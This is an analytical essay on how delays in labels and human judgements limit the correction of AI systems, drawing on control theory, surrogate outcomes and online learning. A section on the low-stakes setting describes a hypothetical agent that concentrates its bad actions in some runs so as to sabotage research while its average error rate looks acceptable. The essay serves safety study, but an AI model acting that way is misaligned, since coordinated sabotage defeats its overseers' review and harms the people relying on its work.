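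Han also found that his method can work even if nobody ever reports a success, as long as the failures of the inferior options are all reported promptly. The method counts every missing result as a success, so only missing failures distort its estimates. For oversight, this suggests that a company gains more from speeding up reports of failure than from speeding up reports in general. If every serious failure came to light within a day, a day of silence would be good evidence of approval.

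### When the system changes before the label arrives

Even a complete and correct label can be out of date. Researchers who study data streams use the term "verification latency" for the time between a prediction and the arrival of its true label. In continual learning, where a model keeps training on a changing stream of data, the usual term is "label delay".

Suppose each update changes a system's behaviour in a share v of situations, picked at random, and labels arrive d updates late. By then, the behaviour has changed at least once in a share 1 − (1 − v)^d of situations. When v is small, this share depends almost entirely on the product v × d, and the labels mostly describe outdated behaviour once the product reaches about 1. If the product is 0.1, about 10% of the labels are outdated. If it is 1, for example after 200 updates that each change 0.5% of situations, 63% are outdated, and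 if it is 3, 95% are.

Labels can mislead well before that point if the company needs to detect small differences. Suppose a system's failure rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a day and labels take 30 days to arrive. The newest labels understate the current failure rate by 3 percentage points. More reviewers would reduce the random error, but the 3-point gap would remain.

*Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of late labels on image classifiers. At each step, the model classified a batch of new images and then trained on labels for images it had seen a fixed number of steps earlier. On CLOC, a stream of 39 million photographs, accuracy was 20.2% without delay and 11.7% with a delay of 100 steps. Each step had 128 images, so that delay was only about 0.03% of the stream. Under the adversarial bounds for plain delay, a delay this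 short relative to the run would do little harm, but those bounds compare the learner with a single fixed choice.

About half the drop in accuracy on CLOC came from the first ten steps of delay. Csaba and colleagues point out that images of the same category tend to arrive in bursts. A model with immediate labels can do well by guessing that the next images will resemble the last ones, and even a short delay makes that guess useless. Some of the drop may therefore come from losing this shortcut rather than from lasting change in the world.

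The effect of lasting change was clearer in Yearbook, a smaller set of portraits that the model sorted into two classes. Men's appearance changed sharply in the 1970s. The model without delay lost a little accuracy and soon recovered, while models with delays of 10 or 50 steps lost more and recovered later. With a delay of 100 steps, about a third of the run, final accuracy was 34 percentage points lower than without delay.

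Extra training on the old labels recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Csaba and colleagues also tried 12 existing methods that learn from the new images before their labels arrive. With the same computing budget, none did better overall than training on the late labels. Their own method searches the stored, labelled images for those most like the new ones and trains on them, so it can help only if the new images resemble old ones. On a stream of landmark photographs, it recovered all the accuracy lost to a ten-step delay. On CLOC with a 100-step delay it recovered 16%, and on Yearbook almost nothing.

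Drift also makes it harder to choose a waiting window, because waiting longer makes the labels more complete but less relevant to the present. In the advertising example with an average delay of five days, a 15-day window captures 95% of purchases. But if 2% of situations change each day, 26% will have changed by the end of the window.

### Early proxies for late outcomes

One way out is to judge a system by an early outcome that predicts the late one, as developers do when a reward model stands in for human judgement. Statisticians call such an early outcome a surrogate. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates to estimate the long-term effect of a treatment, such as a job training programme. They need two sets of data. The first comes from an experiment and shows who received the training and how they did soon afterwards. The second consists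 of other records that show both early and late outcomes, but not who received the training. The method has three steps:

1. Use the second data set to learn how early outcomes predict the late one.
2. Apply this prediction, the surrogate index, to everyone in the experiment.
3. Compare the average prediction for people with and without the training.

The result is valid under three conditions. First, assignment to the training must be random, or as good as random once the analysis accounts for people's earlier characteristics. Second, once the early outcomes are known, knowing whether someone received the training must not help predict the late outcome (surrogacy). In the simplest case, the training affects the late outcome only through the early outcomes. Third, the same early outcomes must lead to the same late outcomes in both data sets (comparability). *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026)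 describes surrogacy and comparability as two kinds of invariance. Surrogacy requires the link between early and late outcomes to be the same with and without the treatment, and comparability requires it to be the same in past and new experiments. Drift can break comparability.

The two data sets cannot show whether these conditions hold, because neither records both the treatment and the late outcome. Athey and colleagues therefore tested the method on a Californian job training programme with nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results from the Riverside site and predicted them using data from three other sites. Six quarters of early outcomes were enough to estimate the actual nine-year effect on employment closely. The standard error was 35% smaller than with the actual long-term results, because the prediction leaves out much of the chance variation in later years.

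Clickbait shows how a surrogate can fail. Suppose that with informative ads, one click in ten led to a purchase. If a new ad brings 1,000 extra clicks, the index predicts 100 extra purchases. But if people clicked only because the headline misled them, there may be no extra purchases. The new ad has increased clicks, the surrogate, without increasing the interest that used to lead to them. Athey and colleagues suggest adding a second surrogate, such as time spent on the website, which would reduce the error but might not remove it.

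In medicine, such failures have led to deaths. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a trial of lorcainide, a drug against irregular heartbeats, in patients with suspected heart attacks. In the sixth week, 2 of the 24 patients examined in the drug group had severe irregularities, compared with 13 of 34 in the placebo group. But by then, 9 of the 48 patients given the drug had died, compared with 1 of the 47 given the placebo. The surrogate, heart rhythm, was also selective, because doctors could measure it only in patients who were still alive and in the study.

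A later trial found the same pattern with related drugs. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to test whether suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent sudden death. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but an interim analysis in 1989 showed that two of them, encainide and flecainide, increased mortality.

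A surrogate can mislead even if the whole effect of a treatment passes through it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) considers hidden factors that influence both the early and the late outcome. For example, loyal customers may use a service more and stay longer. Heavy use then looks like a cause of staying in past data, and a company may choose a change that increases use but drives customers away.

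Once the late outcomes arrive, a company can check how far off its proxy was. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this for 1,098 variants that Netflix had tried on its users, in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. Conclusions based on 14 days of data agreed with the effects measured on day 63 in about 95% of cases. This is encouraging, although agreement is easy to reach if most variants have no clear effect at either date. However, *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) notes that an accurate prediction in one trial does not imply accuracy in others, and suggests studying how the errors vary across many trials.

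A learner can also use early signs without relying on them permanently. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, studied podcast recommendations at Spotify, where the goal was for users to keep returning to a show over 60 days. Their system first uses complete records of older shows to estimate how early and late listening are related. It then updates its forecast for each new show daily as listening data arrive. As the 60 days pass, actual listening gradually replaces the forecast.

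In a simulation with 200 shows, this method did almost as well as an imaginary learner that saw all 60 days at once. A learner that waited for the full result did poorly until day 60. One that looked only at whether users came back on the second day recommended the wrong shows throughout.

In a second simulation, a new show replaced one of the 60 available shows every day. By the time the waiting learner had a show's full results, that show was about to leave the catalogue. The waiting learner's regret was equal to or slightly higher than that of the learner with the second-day proxy, and more than twice that of the method with daily updates.

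Spotify then compared daily updates with its existing 60-day model in a live test. With daily updates, each recommendation users saw for a recently released show led to nearly 30% more first listens and over 50% more listening over the following 60 days. Across all shows, long-term listening rose while first listens fell slightly, so a company that tracked only first listens would have judged the change a failure.

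The method still depends on new shows being comparable to older ones, because its starting estimate comes from the older shows. When the researchers replaced that estimate with an uninformative one in a simulation, the daily updates did no better than waiting 60 days. If a new kind of show attracts listeners with different habits, the early forecasts may be wrong until enough of its own long-term results arrive.

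## Theory: how much delay a feedback loop can bear before it becomes unstable

An accurate label can still do damage if it arrives late, because the problem may have shrunk by the time someone acts on it, and a correction of the original size then overshoots. Engineers use control theory, the study of feedback, to work out when late corrections start to enlarge an error instead of reducing it. The delay at which this happens depends mainly on the gain, or strength of correction, and on how fast the error grows by itself.

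### Correcting a steady error

Consider an assistant that refuses too many harmless requests. Its developer learns the excess refusal rate from surveys that take 30 days to come in, and every day relaxes the assistant's rules in proportion to the latest figure. If x is the excess, τ the delay and k the gain, then

x′(t) = −k × x(t − τ),

where x′ is the rate at which the excess changes. A gain of 0.02 per day means that the developer removes 2% of the reported excess each day. The excess doesn't grow by itself, so without delay any positive gain would eliminate it. With the delay, the developer goes on relaxing the rules for 30 days after the excess has reached zero, and the assistant becomes too permissive. The developer then tightens the rules, again for too long.

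These swings die out if the gain is small and grow if it is large. On the dividing line they continue forever at the same size, which makes the limit easy to calculate:

1. Write the steady swing as x(t) = sin(ωt), where ω is its frequency. Its rate of change is ω cos(ωt), the same kind of wave a quarter of a cycle ahead.
2. The correction, −k sin(ωt − ωτ), has to equal that rate of change. The shortest delay at which the two waves line up is a quarter of a cycle, so ωτ = π/2. Their heights match only if ω = k.
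3. Together, these conditions give kτ = π/2, or about 1.57.

The loop is stable only if kτ is below π/2, where k is the fraction of the reported excess that the developer removes per day and τ is the delay in days. With a delay of 30 days, the developer must therefore remove less than 5.2% of the reported excess per day. At that limit, a full swing from too cautious to too permissive and back takes four times the delay, or 120 days.

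A stable loop may still overshoot several times before it settles. To avoid overshoot, kτ must be at most 1/e, about 0.37, which here means removing no more than 1.2% a day. A gain at this limit reduces the excess faster in the long run than any other constant gain, but still only by a factor of about 2.7 every 30 days. Late corrections therefore have to be gentle, and they take a few times as long as the delay to work.

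Engineers call the longest delay at which a loop stays stable its delay margin. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) calculates it by dividing the phase margin, which is how far a swing can be shifted before the loop becomes unstable, by the frequency at which the loop neither amplifies nor weakens a swing. In the refusal example, the phase margin is a quarter of a cycle (π/2 radians) and the frequency is k, so the delay margin is again π/(2k). *Adaptive Control* recommends that a loop tolerate at least one more measurement interval of delay than it normally has. If the surveys came in weekly, the developer would plan for a delay of 37 days instead of 30 and keep the gain below 4.2% a day.

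### Correcting in steps

Training adjusts a model in separate steps. If a learner removes a share a of the error it observed d steps ago, the error follows x(t+1) = x(t) − a × x(t−d). In a steady swing that turns through an angle θ at each step, successive errors differ by 2 sin(θ/2) times the height of the swing, so a must equal 2 sin(θ/2). The correction lines up with this difference first at θ = π/(2d+1). The loop is therefore stable only if

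a < 2 × sin(π / (2(2d+1))).

| Delay d (steps) | Limit on step size a |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.016 |

Without delay, even a learner that corrects by almost twice the error will settle, because each overshoot is smaller than the last. With a delay of two turns of the tap, as in the shower example, the limit falls to 0.62 times the error, which is why correcting by the full error made the swings grow and correcting by one-fifth of it worked. For a long delay d, the limit is close to π/(2d+1), so doubling the delay roughly halves the largest safe step. The learning rate in the bandit method of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had to shrink with delay in much the same way, although their aim was low regret rather than stability.

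Two groups derived this limit for neural networks in 2019. *PipeMare* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) first simulated a single variable with a step size of 0.2. The simulation diverged with a delay of 10 steps, as expected from the formula, which gives a maximum of 7. The paper then fitted a linear model with 12 variables, and training failed at almost exactly the predicted combinations of delay and step size.

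In a neural network, the effective gain is the learning rate multiplied by the sharpness of the solution, which is how steeply the training loss curves upward around it. Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (*At Stability's Edge*, 2019) trained an image classifier without delay until it settled, then introduced a delay, changed the learning rate and watched whether the network left its solution. The highest learning rate at which it stayed was inversely proportional to the delay. At a given learning rate, delay therefore makes sharper solutions unreachable, so it can change what a network learns as well as how fast. The researchers also calculated that when the delay varies at random, the safe learning rate is still inversely proportional to the average delay.

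Yang and colleagues also trained a translation network from scratch with delayed updates. At the usual learning rate it barely learned, scoring at most 1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. When they divided the early learning rate by the delay, it reached 34.1, compared with 34.5 for training without delay, but needed about twice as many passes through the data. For language models trained by reinforcement learning, *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) likewise reports that training becomes unstable when the product of staleness and learning rate exceeds a roughly constant value.

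### Errors that grow by themselves

Gentle correction works only if the error waits for it. Imagine an assistant that keeps training on its own conversations, so that any tilt in its tone, whether towards flattery or towards bluntness, doubles every day. If ρ is the growth rate, the tilt follows

x′(t) = ρ × x(t) − k × x(t − τ).

For daily doubling, ρ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per day. The gain now has to exceed ρ. Otherwise, even with no delay, the tilt grows faster than the developer can correct it.

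At the limit of stability the tilt again swings steadily, and matching the waves gives two conditions, k cos(ωτ) = ρ and k sin(ωτ) = ω. Dividing the second by the first gives tan(ωτ) = ω/ρ, so the critical delay is arctan(ω/ρ)/ω. The arctangent of a positive number is smaller than the number, so this delay is always shorter than 1/ρ. Once the delay reaches 1/ρ, no gain can stabilise the loop. For a tilt that doubles daily, 1/ρ is 1.44 days.

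Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of Nonautonomous Linear Parabolic Equations with Inputs Subject to Time-Delay*, express the critical delay in terms of the gain, as arccos(ρ/k)/√(k² − ρ²). For a tilt that doubles daily, their formula gives these values:

| Gain, as a multiple of the growth rate | Longest stable delay | Time to halve the tilt if there were no delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 32 hours | 10 days |
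| 1.5 | 26 hours | 2 days |
| 2 | 21 hours | 1 day |
| 5 | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| 10 | 5 hours | 2.7 hours |

To tolerate a long delay, a developer has to set the gain barely above the growth rate, and then even prompt corrections take many days to have much effect. With a delay of exactly one day, only gains between 1 and about 1.67 times the growth rate work. If the developer wrongly assumes that the tilt doubles every two days and sets the gain at 1.5 times that slower growth rate, the gain will be below the true minimum.

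The growth rate matters far more than the delay in hours. A tilt that doubles every month allows a delay of up to 43 days, while one that doubles every hour allows up to 87 minutes. If the tilt fades by itself, there is no limit, because the developer can leave it alone.

### The limit for better controllers

A controller that also reacts to how fast the error was changing can bear a longer delay than one that only corrects in proportion to the old error, but there is still a limit. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018), in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, report a 2007 result by Middleton and Miller. For a single error that grows steadily at rate ρ, no linear time-invariant controller has a delay margin above 2/ρ, though some come arbitrarily close. "Linear" means that the controller responds twice as strongly to a history of errors twice as large, and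 "time-invariant" means that it follows the same rule at all times. If the error doubles daily, as in the earlier example, the limit is 2.9 days, so a judgement that takes three days to take effect would be too late for any such controller.

This limit applies to uncertain delays, because Ringh and colleagues define the delay margin so that a single controller must work for every delay from zero up to the margin. This is demanding because a controller suited to three-day-old reports may respond badly to one that arrives within the hour. A company whose reviews sometimes take minutes and sometimes take days needs such a controller, unless it records the age of each report and adjusts its response accordingly.

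*An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2019) reports that for most systems in which several errors grow at once, only upper and lower bounds on the largest possible delay margin are known. The paper also notes that controllers outside the linear time-invariant class can handle any delay up to a limit chosen in advance, however large. Kunisch and Rodrigues point out that in some systems described by wave-like equations, feedback that works without delay can fail with an arbitrarily short delay.

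### Predicting the present from an old report

If the delay is known, a controller can estimate the current error and respond to it. In the shower, the bather feels water one degree too warm and turns the tap down by the full degree. The water still feels too warm at the next two chances to adjust it, but a bather who remembers the first adjustment knows cooler water is coming and leaves the tap alone. The full correction, which made the swings grow before, now removes the error in one adjustment.

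The controller estimates the current size of a growing error by multiplying the last observed error by e^(ρτ), the factor by which it grows during the delay, and subtracting the effects of all corrections made since that observation. Suppose a three-day-old report shows a tilt of 1 point, and the tilt doubles daily. Uncorrected, it would now be 8 points. If the developer made a correction of 2 points yesterday, its effect has also doubled, to 4 points, so the current tilt should be 4. A developer who looked only at the report would correct for 1 point, and one who forgot yesterday's correction would correct for 8.

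The electrical engineer Otto Smith introduced such a predictor in 1957. *Reduced-order Smith predictor for state feedback control with guaranteed stability* (2025) explains that the predictor makes the loop behave as it would without the delay, except that everything happens later by the length of the delay. Smith's version suits systems that are stable on their own. Cao, Cowan and Freudenberg note in *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay* (2022) that it cannot stabilise most unstable systems, but that methods which continuously estimate the system's current state can. According to Li, Shang and Diagne in *Multi-layer Predictor Feedback Design* (2026), Zvi Artstein later showed how to convert a system with a constant delay into an equivalent one without delay, and researchers have since extended prediction to delays that vary with time or with the state of the system.

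With an exact model and a known delay, prediction can stabilise a loop at any delay. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) notes that, in practice, engineers seldom know either exactly. In one simulation in *Stabilization of Linear Switched Systems with Long Constant Input Delay* (2025), a predictor still worked when the delay was 5% longer or shorter than assumed, but a mismatch of about 7% led to instability or very poor performance. For a nominal delay of 30 days, 7% is about two days. The figure applies only to that system, but the time people take to review a case often varies by much more.

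An error in the assumed growth rate makes predictions less accurate as the delay gets longer. If a developer assumes daily doubling but the tilt grows 10% faster, a prediction from a three-day-old report will be 19% too low, and one from a ten-day-old report will be half the true value.

Measurement errors grow too. If the reported tilt is wrong by 0.1 points, the prediction is wrong by 0.8 points after three days and by 12.8 after a week. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, prove that in a linear feedback loop the worst-case amplification of measurement noise is at least e^(ρτ) for any controller.

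Their example is a person balancing a stick on one hand, with about 0.3 seconds between seeing and moving. A shorter stick falls faster, so its growth rate is higher. If the person watches the upper third of the stick, their formula gives a minimum amplification of 2.6 for a light stick 1.5 metres long and 6.5 for one a quarter as long. If the person instead watches a point a third of the way up the long stick, the amplification is at least 15, because that point shows less clearly where the stick is going. The choice of what to measure can therefore matter more than the delay, and an overseer who watches a poor proxy may gain little from watching it promptly.

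Even a perfect predictor cannot correct for a new fault until the first report of it arrives, and the fault grows unchecked until then. After that, prediction keeps the loop stable, provided that the response can be large enough.

### When repair capacity runs out

The models so far let the correction be as large as the error requires, but real repairs have a maximum rate. A fault that spreads from one customer account to another, for example because agents copy a bad instruction from shared notes, may affect more accounts than the staff can repair. Overshoot is not a danger here, since nobody can repair more accounts than are affected, but there is a deadline for starting repairs. The following derivation comes from the growth equation and is not a published estimate for any real system.

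Let x be the number of affected accounts, ρ its growth rate and U the largest number of repairs per day. Once repairs begin at full capacity, x′ = ρx − U. The number falls only if ρx is below U, so the fault is reversible only while x is below U/ρ. Starting from x0 accounts, the fault reaches x0 × e^(ρτ) accounts after a delay of τ. Staff can therefore still reverse it only if

τ < (1/ρ) × ln(U / (ρ × x0)).

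With one affected account at the start, daily doubling and 100 repairs a day, the threshold is 144 accounts and the deadline is 7.2 days. The work needed rises steeply just before the deadline:

| Repairs begin | Accounts affected by then | Time to repair them all | Repairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | 32 | 9 hours | 36 |
| Day 6 | 64 | 20 hours | 85 |
| Day 7 | 128 | 3.1 days | 315 |
| Day 8 | 256 | never | no limit |

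If staff start repairs on day 7, when 128 accounts are affected, they need 315 repairs to clear the fault because it keeps spreading while they work. If they start a day later, the number of affected accounts keeps growing even with everyone at work, at first by 77 a day and then faster.

The deadline grows only with the logarithm of repair capacity, so ten times as many repairs per day would extend it by just 3.3 days, to 10.5. Slowing the spread helps more. If the fault doubled every two days instead of every day, the original staff would have 16 days. A company could slow the spread by restricting which agents may write to the shared notes, even before it understands the fault.

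Staff can also estimate the deadline during an incident. If the count of affected accounts rises from 20 to 80 in four days, it is doubling every two days. At 100 repairs a day, the staff have 3.7 days left. But if the count of 80 is already two days old, the current number is probably 160 and they have 1.7 days left.

Epidemiologists have studied the same problem in contact tracing, in which health workers find and isolate people who may have caught a disease. Contreras, Dehning and colleagues (2021), in *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate*, simulated the coronavirus in a country of 80 million people and added 4,000 infections from abroad, most of them within a week. Health workers contained the simulated outbreak when they could trace contacts for up to about 718 new cases a day, but lost control when the limit was 470.

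With the larger capacity, the tracers could manage a single, slightly smaller influx of 3,331 infections. When an influx of that size recurred every six weeks, the second wave overwhelmed them because they had not yet cleared the cases from the first. With three months between waves, they kept control until the third. A team that can handle one incident in time can therefore still fall behind over a series of them.

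Overload also lengthens the delay. Contreras and colleagues explain that beyond the capacity limit, tracing eventually takes longer than the roughly four days between one infection and the next, which makes it ineffective. Queues of flags awaiting review can have the same effect in AI oversight.

Other epidemic models also suggest that tracing fails abruptly and that extra capacity helps little. In *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing*, tracing suppressed an outbreak in which each infected person would otherwise infect 2.3 others. At 2.7, cases eventually exceeded testing capacity, and about half the population became infected. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* estimates that the early outbreak in China grew at a rate of 0.25 per day. At that rate, a tenfold increase in tracing capacity would delay overload by only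 about nine days.

The parallel with epidemics is imperfect because infected people recover without help, whereas a corrupted account may stay corrupted. A company can also often disconnect a faulty system faster than a government can isolate a population. Exponential growth ends once there are no more accounts to affect. With 10,000 accounts and daily doubling, that would happen after about two weeks, a week after 100 repairs a day would stop being enough to contain the fault.

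### How well linear models fit learning systems

The stability formulas describe a single error near a fixed target. A neural network has millions or billions of weights, its loss surface changes shape as it trains, and modern optimisers, the methods that turn errors into weight updates, adjust their own step sizes. Experiments by Giladi and Yang and their colleagues show that the inverse relation between delay and learning rate still holds despite some of this complexity. Later work on language models shows that how much damage delay does can depend on details the one-variable model leaves out.

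When developers split a large model across many chips that don't wait for one another, some updates arrive late and are applied to weights that have since changed. In *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier*, Zmushko, Petrov and colleagues (2026) trained models of 360 million parameters with a delay of one step. They used two optimisers that had both worked well without delay. The delay raised the final loss by 0.278 with AdamW, long the standard optimiser, but by only 0.012 with the newer Muon.

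*Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation* (Jung, Shin and Lee, 2026) offers an explanation for why Adam-type optimisers, which include AdamW, cope poorly with delay. These optimisers choose a separate step size for each weight. If the steepest direction of the loss surface involves many weights, separate step sizes fit it poorly and the updates zigzag along it. A delayed update may then move the weights in the opposite direction to the one now required. A one-variable model cannot capture this effect because it has no directions that involve several weights. In the paper's experiments, splitting the same model into more stages lengthened the delay and slowed training by a factor of up to 5.8. Aligning the optimiser's step sizes with the steep directions cut training steps by 82% compared with the best existing method for delayed updates.

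Advice based on the linear analysis can even be wrong. In their analysis, Giladi and colleagues found that momentum, which blends earlier updates into each new one, narrowed the range of stable learning rates, and they suggested turning it off when delays are long. Zmushko and colleagues found that more momentum consistently reduced the damage from a one-step delay. The two results concern different things, since Giladi and colleagues analysed simple gradient descent near a solution and Zmushko and colleagues measured the final loss of whole training runs with other optimisers. Still, a developer who turned off momentum in a language model's training because of the earlier advice could make the training worse.

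Prediction carries over better. Zmushko and colleagues reduced the remaining damage by guessing the missing update. They assumed that the last change would continue, so they used twice the latest available update minus the one before it. With this correction and Muon, a 10-billion-parameter model reached the same final loss as one trained without delay. Such a guess works over one step, but Leong and Doyle's amplification result suggests that it would become less reliable over many steps wherever errors grow.

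Human oversight departs further from the linear models. A training system can track how many steps late an update is and make thousands of small corrections. People take varying amounts of time to judge, and a company may respond with one large change, such as a retrained model or a new rule. The company can also switch the system off, which stops it from adding to the error and makes overshoot irrelevant. But if agents have already copied a bad instruction elsewhere, it may keep spreading after the shutdown, in which case the repair deadline still applies.

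## Theory: harm that cannot be undone before the judgement arrives

Some harm can be repaired before a deadline, but other harm is permanent from the start. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a setting in which developers can accept late judgements because no single case matters much.

### The low-stakes setting

In Christiano's low-stakes setting, a system's behaviour matters only on average, over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most damage any single decision can do, and let k be the latency, here the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect. The stakes are low if ρk, the most damage the system can do before then, is small compared with everything at stake. The damage from a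 decision includes its later consequences, so the permanent loss of a database counts in full at the moment of deletion.

If the training objective rewards the right behaviour, developers can then rely on online training, which means that they keep retraining the system on the decisions it meets in use:

1. Imagine an aligned system, one that does what its developers intend, and hand its decisions over to the real system one at a time. Each handover costs at most ρ, and these costs add up to the total gap between the two systems.
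2. The objective measures these costs, so training on recent decisions makes the system choose better ones.
3. When conditions change, the system may decide badly for a while. Retraining on the new cases takes effect after k decisions, and the damage until then is at most ρk.
4. By the logic of online learning, the total gap over T decisions grows only as ρk√T. The average gap per decision, ρk/√T, shrinks towards zero.

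The system never has to get an unfamiliar case right the first time, because its developers can tolerate the mistake. Their remaining problem is finding a good objective, which Christiano wanted to isolate. With ρ = 1, k = 100 and a million decisions, the average gap is about 0.1, ignoring constants. Step 4 is the least secure, because proofs of such bounds for gradient descent need a loss surface shaped like a single bowl, which neural networks don't have. Christiano expected neural networks to behave similarly anyway.

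A system can do harm even when each of its decisions has low stakes. If people can't tell which small decisions are bad, the objective is wrong, and thousands of steps that look innocent can add up to a disaster.

### When a burst or a single act is enough

Step 3 offers no reassurance if ρk is large. If each action of the agent from the first section can cost at most €1, the agent can do up to €201,600 of damage during a week-long review but only €600 during a half-hour one. But if one action can destroy data worth €10 million, faster correction can't reduce the possible loss below €10 million, because that much can be lost even when k is 1.

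An error can also disable the means of correcting it. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay on the risks of superintelligent AI, gives the example of the Viking 1 lander on Mars, which NASA had designed to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. In Christiano's terms, this single decision made k infinite, because the lander could receive no further updates and the engineers could not reverse this one.

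Buhl and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, sketch how a company could deliberately keep the stakes low. Their example is an AI agent that does research in an offline data centre. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out a paper. The company then resets the data centre. It judges every action through debates, in which AI systems challenge each other's claims, and retrains the agent every k steps. The safety argument depends on how many bad actions the agent takes in one run and how many it would take to sabotage the research.

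Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, 0.1% of actions are bad, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. The average run then contains ten bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is about 1 in 4 million. But Buhl and colleagues are mainly concerned about a system that coordinates its errors. If it behaved perfectly in two runs out of three and took 30 bad actions in the third, its error rate would still be 0.1%, but it would sabotage a third of its runs. If one bad action were enough for sabotage, nearly every run would be sabotaged even if errors were independent. Buhl and colleagues say that their argument breaks down in such high-stakes cases, and that with current techniques it is not strong even when the stakes are low.

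### Why averages are no comfort

Suppose that over a million decisions, system A causes 1,000 losses of 1 each, while system B causes one loss of 1,000,000. B's error rate is a thousandth of A's, but its total loss is a thousand times as large. If overseers judge A's early errors and correct it after a tenth of its decisions, they prevent about 900 of the 1,000 losses. They can judge B's only error just as quickly, but the whole loss has already occurred by then.

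B's average loss looks alarming only after the large loss has happened. Suppose B has a one-in-a-billion chance of that loss at each decision. Its expected loss is then 0.001 per decision, the same as A's, but there is a 99.9% chance that a million decisions by B will show no loss at all. Reviewers would need about three billion decisions without such a loss to say with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in a billion.

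The regret guarantees do not help, because they grow with the largest possible loss. With a largest loss of 1 and a delay of 100 rounds over a million rounds, the earlier bound on average regret was 0.008. If the largest loss is 1,000,000 instead, the bound becomes about 8,000.

Some losses end the process, so later rounds cannot make up for them. A system with a 0.1% chance of such a loss in each round has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds and a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. A system that learns steadily may still not survive. Suppose the average chance of catastrophe per round falls as 1/√T, a typical rate in online learning. The average is then 10% over 100 rounds and 1% over 10,000, but the per-round chances add up to 10 in the shorter run and 100 in the longer one. The learner improves by the usual measure while its survival becomes less likely. For the total risk to vanish,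 the average has to fall faster than 1/T.

### Asking before acting

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) adopts this stricter target. In each round of the model, a learner sees a situation and either acts on its own or asks a mentor and copies what the mentor would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, which here means any irreparable harm. The product of these chances over all rounds is the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The learner should come close to the mentor's overall chance while asking for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

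Trial and error cannot reliably prevent irreversible harm. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner can find out which is which only by taking one of them, and it cannot then reverse the choice.

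Occasional help is not enough in general either. The 2024 paper proves that if the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help falls to zero, the learner is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and the learner cannot use an answer about one section to work out the safe action in another.

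With 100,000 sections, 10 million rounds and 10,000 questions, at least 90% of the sections never receive a question. The learner has to guess in those sections and is wrong about half the time, which comes to about 4.5 million rounds. In a version of the construction where each wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 400,000, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

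The results are better if the mentor follows a rule that a learner could pick up in ordinary online learning. Plaut and colleagues propose an algorithm that occasionally asks the mentor at random to find out which candidate rules fit, which limits the number of mistakes. It also asks whenever the current situation is too unlike every recorded situation in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is considering, which limits how dangerous each mistake can be. As runs get longer, both the added risk of catastrophe and the share of rounds with a question approach zero.

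This guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- An action the mentor chose in one situation must be almost as safe in similar situations.
- The learner must measure similarity correctly. In practice this would take a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has.
- The learner must know the set of possible rules that includes the mentor's.
- The mentor must almost never cause a catastrophe, because the guarantee only says that the learner will do nearly as well.
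- The mentor's answer must arrive before the learner acts.

Under the last assumption, nothing else happens while the learner waits, so the model leaves out oversight latency. But a self-driving car two seconds from a collision cannot wait five seconds for an answer.

The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to environments where actions permanently change what happens next. It compares the learner with the mentor on the mentor's own path. Some earlier guarantees compared a learner only with the best it could still do from its current position, so a learner stuck where every action was equally bad counted as faultless.

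The learner still requests help many times under the new bound. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, it makes about 32,000 requests if a single number describes each situation, but about 530,000 if the description takes ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues suggest that existing data could reduce the number of requests by giving the learner a starting point.

### When the answer comes one round late

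*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) examines what happens when the person does not respond to a question at once. A warehouse robot's sensors show that a shelf bracket is giving way, so a fast retrieval would probably topple the stack. The operator cannot see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. A retrieval is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. Her expected gain is 49, so she would let the robot continue.

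Asking her carries a penalty of 100. The robot doesn't know her priorities and estimates a 50% chance that she would want to stop a hazardous retrieval. If she understands the question as a warning and reacts immediately, asking is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 100/840, or about 12%. If she treats the question as routine, she relies on her own estimate and lets the retrieval go ahead, so asking achieves nothing.

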